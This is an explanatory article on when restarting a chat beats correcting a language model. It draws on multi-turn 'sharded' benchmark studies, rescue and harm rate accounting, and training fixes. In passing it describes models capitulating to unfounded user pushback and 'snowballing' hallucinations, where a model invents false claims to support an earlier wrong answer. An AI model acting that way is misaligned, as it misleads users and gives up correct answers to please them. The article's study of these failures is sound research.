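# When starting a fresh conversation beats correcting a language model mid-dialogue

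## What can you do when a language model gets something wrong in a conversation?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to reply to messages. They sometimes give wrong answers, and a user who notices a mistake can try to get it fixed in the same conversation or start a new one.

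Correcting the model in the same conversation is the obvious choice, since that is how people correct each other. However, the wrong answer normally remains in the text the model reads before every later reply. Starting a new conversation removes the wrong answer, along with anything useful the old conversation had settled. Which works better depends on why the model went wrong and what the user can tell it.

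### What the model reads between turns

A model's knowledge and skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A conversation doesn't change the weights. If a user explains a mistake and the next answer is right, the model hasn't learned from the explanation as it would from training. The explanation was part of the text the model used to write its reply.

The context changes from turn to turn. It is everything the model reads before it replies, including system instructions, documents, tool results, any stored memory, and the transcript of messages so far from both sides. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to a working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model was trained on.

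Normally the whole transcript goes back to the model with every new message. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the service is stateless by default, so the developer's program has to send the full history each time. OpenAI describes requests to its own models in the same way. A developer can therefore write earlier "model" messages by hand, and the model will carry on from them.

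Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so that the developer sends only the newest message, though OpenAI still bills for all the earlier text as input. In a long conversation, a service may replace the older turns with a summary, which is called compaction. Recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user, and this reasoning can go back to the model on later turns. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns developers not to change earlier messages, because a change to one can invalidate the reasoning that came after it. Depending on the settings, the service may then reject the request or drop that reasoning.

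Each reply also involves chance. At every step the model gives a score to each possible next token (a token is a word, part of a word or a single character). The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token accordingly. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the top scorers. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

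$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is partway through writing a database query and can continue with only two words: `status`, with a score of 2, or `order_date`, with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the model writes `status` 73% of the time. That rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. Whichever word the model writes becomes part of the text, and the rest of the query has to follow from it.

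The same prompt, sent twice, can produce one right answer and one wrong one. Even setting the temperature to zero does not make the output fully repeatable, and many developers can no longer do that. Real Python reports that Anthropic rejects any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

### A misread query and seven ways to respond

Suppose an analyst at an online shop shows a model the layout of two tables, one of customers and one of orders, and asks for a query that counts "active customers in March". The customer table has a column called `status`, which marks accounts as active or closed. The model's query counts the accounts open in March and returns 4,800. The analyst meant customers who had bought something that month, and knows the figure should be nearer 1,900.

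The query runs without an error, and the model's interpretation of "active" was understandable. The analyst now has at least seven options, which differ in what the model reads next.

| What the analyst does | What the model reads before its next reply | Is the wrong query still there? | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a check | The request, the wrong query, "Please check your answer" | Yes | Nothing |
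| Objects | The request, the wrong query, "That's not right" | Yes | The analyst's disagreement |
| Gives a specific correction | The request, the wrong query, "By active I mean they placed an order in March" | Yes | The missing definition |
| Edits the earlier message | The request, reworded to include the definition | No | The missing definition |
| Restarts with the same prompt | The original request | No | Nothing |
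| Makes a consolidated restart | One new message with the tables, the definition and every other requirement so far | No | The missing definition |
| Draws several answers and votes | The original request, separately for each answer | No | Nothing |

When the user only asks the model to check its answer, the model gets no new information from a person, a tool or a test. Researchers call revising an answer under these conditions intrinsic self-correction. In the analyst's case, a check would find little wrong, because the query correctly answers a question that the analyst did not mean to ask.

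Pushback, which is an objection without a reason, adds a little more information. It signals that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is in the dates, the way the query joins the tables, or the meaning of "active". Users can also push back by mistake. If the query had been right, the same objection might have led the model to abandon it, which is called capitulation.

The specific correction gives the model the information it needed, but the wrong query stays in the context, so the model generates its next reply from both the query and the correction. The harm that wrong or stale material like this does to later answers is called context contamination, or sometimes context pollution.

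In a conversation this short, editing the first message and making a consolidated restart are nearly the same. They differ more when the trouble begins later. If it began at the ninth message, the analyst can edit that message and keep the eight before it, including whatever good and bad material they hold. A consolidated restart drops all eight, so the analyst has to write out what mattered in them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a close experimental counterpart to the consolidated restart, a single prompt that lists as bullet points the pieces of a request that would otherwise arrive over several messages. If an assistant stores memories across chats, even a new conversation may be affected by earlier ones.

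If a conversation contains only one request, restarting with the same prompt just draws another answer from the same distribution. Resampling does this on purpose, perhaps five or ten times, without showing the model its earlier answers. Self-consistency then takes the most common final answer, which here is the count that most of the queries return. If most of the queries share the misreading, that count will reflect it.

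### When an intervention helps on balance

Any of these moves can correct a wrong answer, but most can also make a right answer wrong.

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before the intervention. The rescue rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the intervention turns right, and the harm rate $h$ is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)r$$

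The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong ones that recover. The intervention gains $(1-a)r$ and loses $ah$, so it raises accuracy only when $(1-a)r$ is larger than $ah$. Rearranged, that condition is

$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}$$

Several papers use this accounting under different names. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applies the same split to intrinsic self-correction and calls rescue "recovery". Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the formula is an identity, so it holds for any step with a before and an after, as long as the same rule scores the same tasks both times. But the two rates are specific to the model, wording and set of tasks, and a different way of asking can change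 both.

Suppose a model writes 100 database queries, gets 80 right, and is then asked to check every one. If it corrects 30% of the wrong queries (the rescue rate) and spoils 10% of the right ones (the harm rate), it gains 6 right answers and loses 8. The total drops to 78, even though the model is three times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. Checking breaks even when the initial accuracy is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. A weaker model that began with 60 right answers and had the same two rates would gain 12, lose 6 and finish at 66.

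The more accurate a model already is, the harder it is to improve its answers by intervening on all of them. According to Reitich, the rescue rate must be more than 3 times the harm rate for a net gain at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a harm rate above 1 in 19 leads to a net loss even if the intervention rescues every wrong answer.

Repeating the request does not get around this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves toward the break-even point, $r/(r+h)$, wherever it began. With the invented rates above, the stronger model falls from 80% to 78% to 76.8% and continues toward 75%, while the weaker one climbs toward 75%. The derivation assumes that the model sees only its latest answer in each round. In an ordinary chat,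 old answers and objections accumulate, so there is less reason to expect the rates to hold steady.

All of this applies to someone who intervenes without knowing which answers are wrong. The analyst already knows that 4,800 is too high. Among answers known to be wrong, $a$ is zero, so the harm rate no longer matters and the best option is the one with the highest rescue rate for the effort. A user can get this knowledge systematically from a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an expert. Harm is still possible when only part of an answer is wrong. A long report with one bad paragraph is wrong as a whole, but a fresh attempt could also make the good paragraphs worse.

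Restarting a one-question conversation with the same prompt does not change average accuracy if the user does it every time, whether or not the first answer looked wrong, and always keeps the second answer. Both answers are draws from the same distribution, so in the long run as many change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This kind of restart is worthwhile when the user has some reason to distrust the first answer.

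### Bad luck, misunderstanding and missing knowledge

The rescue rate is an average across errors that may have quite different causes, and a restart does not affect all of these errors the same way.

Some wrong answers are unlucky draws. For example, a model might answer a query correctly 7 times out of 10, and the user happened to get one of the other 3 answers. Laban and colleagues distinguish aptitude, which is how well a model does in its best runs at a task, from unreliability, which is the gap between its best and worst runs. An unlucky draw is a failure of reliability. In this example, restarting with the same prompt has a 70% chance of producing a correct answer, and the user only needs to know that the first answer was wrong, not why.

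The analyst's problem is a misunderstanding, because the request didn't define "active" and the model guessed. If the model picks the wrong reading 73% of the time, as in the temperature example, then a restart with the same words will also go wrong 73% of the time, because it removes the bad query but leaves the request ambiguous. A consolidated restart should do better, since it removes the guess and adds the definition. A specific correction also adds the definition but leaves the guess in the conversation, and we can't tell how much that matters without testing.

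In other cases the model lacks the knowledge or the ability. For example, the shop may record some accounts under the code 7, and only an internal document explains that these are test accounts, which nobody should count. Starting a fresh conversation won't supply that fact. Somebody has to paste it in, or a retrieval system has to add it to the prompt. If the model has all the facts and still cannot write such a complicated query, restarting with the same prompt will not help much either. The analyst would do better to split the task, let the model run its queries and see the results, or use a stronger model.

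A lucky guess can hide the fact that a model doesn't know the answer. On a yes-or-no question, a guess will be right about half the time, so restarting will often seem to work. Without a way to check the answers, the user can't tell which one is correct.

These causes overlap. A misreading that comes up 73% of the time is partly a matter of luck, and a missing definition is also a missing piece of knowledge. A user who is unsure of the cause can get a rough diagnosis by running the original prompt a few times in separate conversations. If the answers vary and the right one is among them, that suggests bad luck. The same wrong answer every time suggests that the prompt is missing something or the task is beyond the model. The easiest next test is then to add the likeliest missing fact and run the prompt again.

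## How much accuracy is lost when a task is spread over several messages?

People rarely write out everything they want in their first message. An analyst might ask for a count of active customers, then name the month, then explain what "active" means. Laban and Hayashi gave models the same tasks all at once and piece by piece. On average, the models scored 39% lower when a task came in pieces.

The study won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, and its code is public, according to the project's web page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). Several later teams have reused its tasks, so readers can follow the loss in accuracy from the models of early 2025 to those of late 2026.

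### Cutting a request into pieces

The experiments use existing test questions with known answers. One question, from a set of grade-school math problems called GSM8K, is about a boy named Jay who wants to make 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

Laban and Hayashi split a math word problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first shard is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The next four add, in order, that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers after the fourth shard will probably give 3 hours, which is reasonable until the fifth shard arrives and the model has to discard that answer.

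A language model first split the questions into shards and reworded them. The researchers then tested each question with all its shards listed in a single prompt, and discarded it if the score was less than 80% of the score with the original wording. Two of the researchers read every remaining question.

In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards and reveals at most one per message, reworded to fit the tested model's last reply. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. Software scores each answer the model attempts, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out. The scoring favors the conversations because the best attempt counts, and a model can get up to five tries in a five-message conversation but only one when it receives the whole question at once. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that mistakes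 by the simulated user or the scoring software hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of cases.

The study compares five ways of delivering the same information. The scores below are average percentages over four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT | One message that lists every shard | 90.9 | 84.4 |
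| SHARDED | One shard per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| RECAP | A SHARDED conversation, then a last message that restates every shard | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per message, plus a repeat of all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

### The loss in the original study

In the main experiment, the researchers ran FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED on 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest. The six tasks were writing Python functions (Code), writing database queries (Database), writing calls to software tools (Actions), solving math problems (Math), captioning tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. With around 100 questions per task and ten runs of each, they simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

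Every model did worse on every task when the request came one shard at a time. The 39% loss is relative, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. Losses ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to nearly 50% for OLMo 2 13B. Models that write out their reasoning first did no better: OpenAI's o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%. Rewording explains little of the loss, because the models kept 95% of their FULL score when they read all the shards in one list.

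Laban and Hayashi split the loss into aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a question, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When a task was spread over several messages, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th percentile from 70 to 20.

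On pass-or-fail tasks, these definitions make the loss of aptitude look small. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs from a single prompt, but in only six of ten conversations. Its aptitude on that problem is still perfect, but its unreliability has risen from zero to the maximum. Many of these failures are random, so a user who tries again has a reasonable chance of success.

Lowering the temperature does not make multi-message conversations reliable. When the whole request was in one message, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the request was split over several messages, unreliability was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. A one-token difference in an early reply can change everything after it.

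Reliability drops even in short conversations. The researchers split 31 of the more complex requests into versions with one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight.

Part of the trouble seems to be that models answer too early. On Code and Math, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9, against 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. This is only a correlation, and the questions that models answer early may differ in other ways. One conversation shows how an early answer can lead to a wrong final one. The user asked for the total calories in Andrew's pastries before saying what he had baked. Llama 3.1 8B invented four kinds of pastry and was still adjusting their calorie counts three messages later. It finished with 45,000, the figure for the muffins alone, when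 the right total was 85,000.

Even correct answers often contained leftover material from earlier in the conversation. Correct Python programs written over several messages were 27% longer than those written from a single prompt. Summaries also drew more on later messages than on earlier ones. By the eighth message, 20% of the citations in a summary went to documents from that message, and only 8% to documents from the second. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions raised its average only from 59.1 to 60.2.

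Translation showed no such loss. GPT-4o scored 40.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, when it received a German document two sentences at a time, and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes how the earlier ones should be translated, so earlier translations seldom need revision. Laban and Hayashi expect the loss mainly in tasks where several requirements apply to one solution and each new requirement can change all of it.

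### What the results imply for a restart

The comparison between RECAP and CONCAT is the most directly relevant to restarting. In RECAP, the user ends a sharded conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong, restating everything in a list, and asking for another try. In CONCAT, the model reads such a list with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in RECAP and 90.9 in CONCAT, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 and 84.4, respectively.

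The study ran CONCAT on every question, rather than only after a sharded conversation had failed, so 90.9% is not the share of failed conversations that a restart would rescue. But the averages give a minimum for that share. GPT-4o fails in about 41 of 100 sharded conversations and on about 9 of 100 fresh prompts that list every shard. Even if all 9 of those failures were among the 41, a restart would rescue the other 32, or 78%. The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives a minimum of about 69%.

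RECAP's rescue rate can be calculated similarly if the best attempt counts there too. RECAP raises GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, so it rescues 17.5 of every 40.9 failures, or 43%. For GPT-4o-mini, it rescues 32%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of restarting. The researchers had already excluded questions on which models did badly when given the list, and their list was complete, which a user's might not be. RECAP also repeats the simulated user's wording, while CONCAT uses the original shards, so wording may account for some of the difference. A real user also has to notice the failure first. Still, the gap between 43% and at least 78% is wide enough that these problems could shrink it considerably without closing it.

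Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. Repeating all the requirements in every message, as in SNOWBALL, is a weaker substitute and brought GPT-4o only to 65.3.

### Newer models

The models in the original study are now old, so the team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than this, because The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison between SHARDED and CONCAT, and the original loss on that comparison was about 36%.

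Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran FULL and SHARDED on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They scored only the final answer, so a correct guess earlier in the conversation earned no credit. Of 2,989 paired results, 977 showed a clear loss, which on most tasks meant that the model solved a problem from the full prompt but failed it in conversation. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, and a high score on single prompts did not predict a small loss. Replacing the models' earlier replies with neutral text raised scores slightly on average, which suggests that those replies caused part of the loss.

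*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives results by task for eight models, again scoring only the last answer. Spreading a task over several messages lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4%. The table compares two newer models from this paper with GPT-4o from the original study, with the single-prompt score first and the conversation score second. GPT-4o has a slight advantage because its best attempt counted, rather than its last.

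| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 88.4 → 61.3 | 96.0 → 93.0 | 97.0 → 88.0 |
| Math | 93.8 → 67.9 | 95.1 → 76.7 | 95.1 → 65.0 |
| Actions | 96.1 → 65.0 | 86.5 → 41.3 | 95.2 → 51.0 |
| Database | 93.6 → 42.3 | 94.4 → 43.0 | 94.4 → 42.1 |

The loss on Code has nearly disappeared for GPT-5.6 Luna, and Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may explain this. The loss on Database has not changed. Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on it, though they differ greatly in strength. Perhaps they share a default habit, such as building on an early query instead of rewriting it. One of the models, Gemma 4 26B, reached 64% after further training, so the conversations do not impose this limit.

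The loss is smaller when the task is to find a fact. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into clues and tried them on ten models. Scores fell by 17% when the models answered from memory. They fell by 11.7% with a search system that used all the user's messages and by 16.3% with one that used only the latest. Unreliability rose by 47%. Some of this loss came from rewording the questions as clues, since certain search systems did worse even when the clues came in a single message.

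Results from real conversations are harder to interpret because later questions may be more difficult. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) gave models questions and follow-ups that patients had posted on a Reddit forum where doctors reply. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the third. To test whether GPT-5's earlier answers caused the drop, the researchers replaced them with the doctors' answers, but its score on the third question fell further, to 50.0. Of the five models tested, only Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly better with the doctors' answers, by 3.6 points.

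The test is not perfectly controlled, because the doctors wrote about 62 words per answer and GPT-5 wrote 386. GPT-5's own answers may therefore have held details that it could use later. Still, a falling score alone clearly doesn't show that the transcript caused the drop. Sharded experiments avoid this problem by keeping the task the same.

### When the user clarifies or has second thoughts

The simulated users in the original study mostly add information. Real users also clarify what they have said and suggest changes that they may then drop. Chen, Chen and colleagues added these behaviors to 414 of the same tasks. In one example, a shopper is buying 4 bags, and the correct total is $300. The answer stays the same if the user only clarifies that requirement, or suggests 2 bags and then decides against it. If the user goes ahead with the change, the answer becomes $150.

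All of these moves lowered accuracy below that of the plain sharded conversation. On average, clarification lowered it by another 4.4 points, an accepted change by 5.6 and a rejected change by 8.1. Some results were far from these averages. On Code, two neutral clarifications lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 88% to 58%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's only from 93% to 92%.

When a rejected change led to a new error, the rejected material appeared in the wrong answer about 60% of the time. More rounds lowered accuracy further. After four rounds in which the user proposed a change and then rejected it, four models scored an average of 20.8 points lower than in the plain conversation. Four rounds of clarification lowered scores by 8.1 points.

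This problem can also occur in a new conversation if the user's message includes earlier changes to the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested single messages that stated the original task, proposed a change and then rejected it. Accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 91.7% for the original task alone. Proposing and accepting a change in one message lowered accuracy by 5.7 points compared with stating only the new requirement. A consolidated restart should therefore give the current requirements without describing how the user arrived at them.

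### Are the conversations simply ambiguous?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the way users express themselves. A fragment such as "he wants 60" could be a new fact, a correction or a sign that the user accepts the last answer. Training rewards models for being helpful, so a model guesses what a typical user would mean and carries on. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, as a sum over everything the user might intend, $I$:

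$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

$P(R \mid I)$ describes how the model carries out a request once the intention is known, and $P(I \mid C)$ describes how it infers the intention from the conversation. On this account, models remain good at carrying out requests but fail to infer the intention, and larger models or better training alone cannot solve this because the missing information is not in the conversation.

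Strong models also lose accuracy. In one study, GPT-5.2 scored above 90% with full prompts but 48.5% when tasks were split across messages, even though the parts came in a logical order. The study also tested a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. This raised GPT-5.2 to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 60.8% to 81.9%, recovering more than half of what each had lost. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory system that reminded the model of facts from earlier turns added 3 points, while the mediator added 20.

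CONCAT supports part of this argument, since it shows that the models can do the tasks. But it also shows that the information is no longer missing by the end of a sharded conversation, because the list in CONCAT contains the same shards and models do nearly as well with it as with the original request.

How the pieces fit together may still be unclear at the end. RECAP should remove most of that doubt, because the user lists every requirement and says the earlier answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this recovers 17.5 of the 31.8 points between SHARDED and CONCAT, but the other 14.3 points stay lost even though the latest message contains the whole request. GPT-4o-mini recovers 16.1 of 34 points. Ambiguity could therefore explain about half of the loss in these two models, or less, since RECAP also gives the model an extra attempt. Much of the rest probably comes from having the old conversation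 in the context.

Results from the mediator cannot separate these causes, because the mediator both clarifies the request and hides the old conversation from the assistant, which reads only the rewritten request. In effect, it automates starting a fresh conversation with a consolidated request.

### Can training close the gap?

Training has worked better than Liu and colleagues' work suggests. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to do in conversation what they could already do from a single prompt.

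The training has two stages. The model first learns from example conversations to hold off, or to ask for a missing detail, until it has enough to answer. This stage tends to make it hold off too often. In the second stage, the model acts as its own teacher. A frozen copy reads all the shards in one list, while the copy in training reads them spread over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. For each token of the final answer, training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

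$$D_{JS}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The teacher's probabilities are $p$, the student's are $q$, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The teacher and student have the same task information, so any disagreement comes from how that information was delivered.

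On math conversations, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-prompt accuracy and recovered 75% to 100% of the accuracy lost in conversation. The second range is lower because it counts only the lost accuracy. For example, if a model scores 90 from a single prompt and 50 in conversation, and training raises its conversation score to 82, it has reached 91% of its single-prompt score but recovered 32 of the 40 lost points, or 80%. The training included no information about how particular users express themselves, so recovering this accuracy did not require it, at least on these math problems.

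The math-trained models needed further adaptation to recover most of the gap on two other tasks, Database and Actions, but this took at most six hours of computing on one data-center chip.

Chen, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of self-teaching to handle users who change their minds. The teacher model is given a single prompt containing the requirements still in force. Training on new examples of all four tasks raised average accuracy across four models from 40.3% to 51.1%. Actions improved most, by 21.5 points, and Code improved little. In plain sharded conversations, Gemma 4 26B's average accuracy rose from 57% to 76%, about halfway to its single-prompt score of 95%. Some results got worse. When the user proposed a change to a math problem and then rejected it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 38% to 23%.

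Chen, Chen and colleagues describe a related method called MAIGO, which takes its teaching signal from conversations with a cleaned history. Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model works through whole conversations and is rewarded for good outcomes. Liu and colleagues cite a version by Ming Li that rewards both correct answers and abstaining. Chen, Wu and Leskovec point out that a reward at the end of a long conversation does little to show which reply went wrong, whereas self-teaching gives feedback on every token of the final answer.

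Both self-teaching studies trained relatively small models and tested them with simulated users on tasks from the original benchmark. It is unclear how far the gains extend to real users, who may leave out a requirement entirely, or to open-ended work such as planning and creative writing.

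## Why do a model's earlier answers affect its later ones?

GPT-4o did much better when given a list of requirements in a new conversation than when given the same list at the end of a failed one. The old messages themselves therefore seem to hurt its performance. There are three plausible explanations, and more than one may be true.

The model may treat its own past text as evidence. In the analyst's conversation, the earlier query counted open accounts, which gives the model a reason, though a bad one, to think that "active" means open. The model may also continue a pattern. It was trained to predict how a text continues, and after several mistakes the most likely next message may be another mistake. The transcript's length may also be a problem, because the important parts of a long transcript are harder to use even if nothing in it is wrong.

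A restart should help in all three cases, but the alternatives differ. If the model is using one misleading claim as evidence, correcting that claim might be enough. If it is repeating a pattern of mistakes, the pattern may persist until the mistakes are gone from the context. If the problem is length, removing correct material would help too.

### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

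Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own replies cause some of the harm. They took finished sharded conversations, kept every user message, and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new final reply. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, with each combination of model and task weighted equally.

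That small gain is what remains after many rescues and many new errors. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 1,329 of 1,924 conversations had originally ended in a right answer and 595 in a wrong one. Replacing the replies fixed 303 of the wrong answers and spoiled 195 of the right ones. The initial accuracy was therefore 69.1%, the rescue rate 50.9% and the harm rate 14.7%. The accuracy formula gives

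$$0.691 \times (1 - 0.147) + 0.309 \times 0.509 \approx 0.747$$

This is a net gain of 5.6 points. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is about 78%. An answer already known to be wrong has about an even chance of being corrected.

Some of these answers would probably have changed in a plain rerun too. That inflates both rates, but it doesn't explain the net gain.

Replacing the old replies with placeholders raised scores by 0.223 on Actions but lowered them by 0.133 on Code, the programming task. Four of the five models gained on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149.

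There are several possible reasons for this. In a programming conversation, the transcript holds a draft of the program, and a message such as "make it skip blank lines too" means little without that draft. The simulated user had also worded its messages to fit the replies that the researchers later removed. The placeholder may also do harm, because a model could continue a row of "Acknowledged" replies with a short, useless answer. So the negative results don't show that DeepSeek V3.2 is unaffected by its own mistakes, though they do suggest that someone who restarts a programming task should include the current program.

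Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, avoided the placeholder by sending only the user's messages, and tested three older models on 48 sharded math problems. Leaving out the replies raised GPT-4o-mini's final accuracy from 69% to 90% and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. Llama-4 Scout rose from 85% to 96%, which could be due to chance. Across the three models, 34 of 67 failures became successes and 5 of 77 successes became failures. The 51% rescue rate is almost the same as in the larger study, but the harm rate is only 6%, perhaps because solving a math problem depends less on an earlier draft than writing a program does.

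### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing every reply doesn't show which ones did the harm, so Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full prompt. They replaced one reply at a time, starting from the original conversation each time, then replayed the user's later messages and had the model answer them again.

In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one such edit improved the final score. In 100 of those, there was more than one place where an edit helped. On right-or-wrong tasks, a single edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations.

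On average, however, editing a reply had no effect on the score at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation, improved it at 31.5%, and made it worse at 10.8%. An edit's effect had almost no correlation with its distance from the end of the conversation, so a user can't assume that deleting the last exchange will remove the harmful reply.

The 63.7% probably overstates how often one bad reply causes a failure. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six edits on each. Some of these conversations had probably failed by bad luck, so one of six reruns might have succeeded even without an edit. When the researchers reran the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

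### How much of the harm comes from length?

Replacing a reply with one word also makes the transcript shorter. To separate length from content, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short placeholder and by 0.068 with the long one. The margin of error on the difference is about ±0.04, so length could still have a small effect, but the content of the replies accounts for most of the gain.

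These conversations were short, with at most 1,000 tokens per reply, and length matters more in much longer ones. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, a 2025 paper, reports that lengthening the input for math, question-answering and coding tasks reduced five models' performance by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could find all the relevant information. Performance fell by a similar amount when that information came immediately before the question. A restart may therefore help after a long session even if the model has made no mistakes.

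In long conversations, the effects of old errors are hard to separate from the effects of length. Şenol also had models track budgets, stock and similar records for 100 turns, with questions of constant difficulty. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When the models read a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But the summary was short, contained none of the model's errors and supplied the right figures, so any of these could have contributed to the improvement.

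### The model's own answer as evidence

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of how one error leads to others. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 9677 is not prime, and supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677.

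The researchers called this hallucination snowballing. The model commits to an answer before working it out, then writes false claims that fit the answer. In new sessions, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability to spot errors, because every claim in the test was false and a model inclined to say "no" would score well. Asking for the reasoning first removed most of the wrong answers. Many current models reason before they answer, which should make this failure less common.

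Later work confirms that one false claim can lead to others, but the model can't always produce the correct fact instead. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one, and had the models continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When the researchers asked for the missing fact separately, the models got only 2 of 111 right.

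The two studies have different implications for restarting. GPT-4 could check a proposed factor of 9677 once its earlier answer was no longer in the conversation. The models in the later study mostly did not know the fact they needed, and a new conversation would not have supplied it.

Larger models make fewer false claims, but their false claims are more likely to come in runs. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Despite the paper's title, the larger model made fewer errors in both cases. Its error rate after a true claim was 29%, compared with 74% for the smaller model, and the ratios imply rates after a false claim of about 50% and 80%. Some runs of errors may reflect a hard topic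 rather than the influence of one claim on the next. But when Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the word choices between two false claims, 21% to 60% of the second ones disappeared, so part of the effect seems to be causal.

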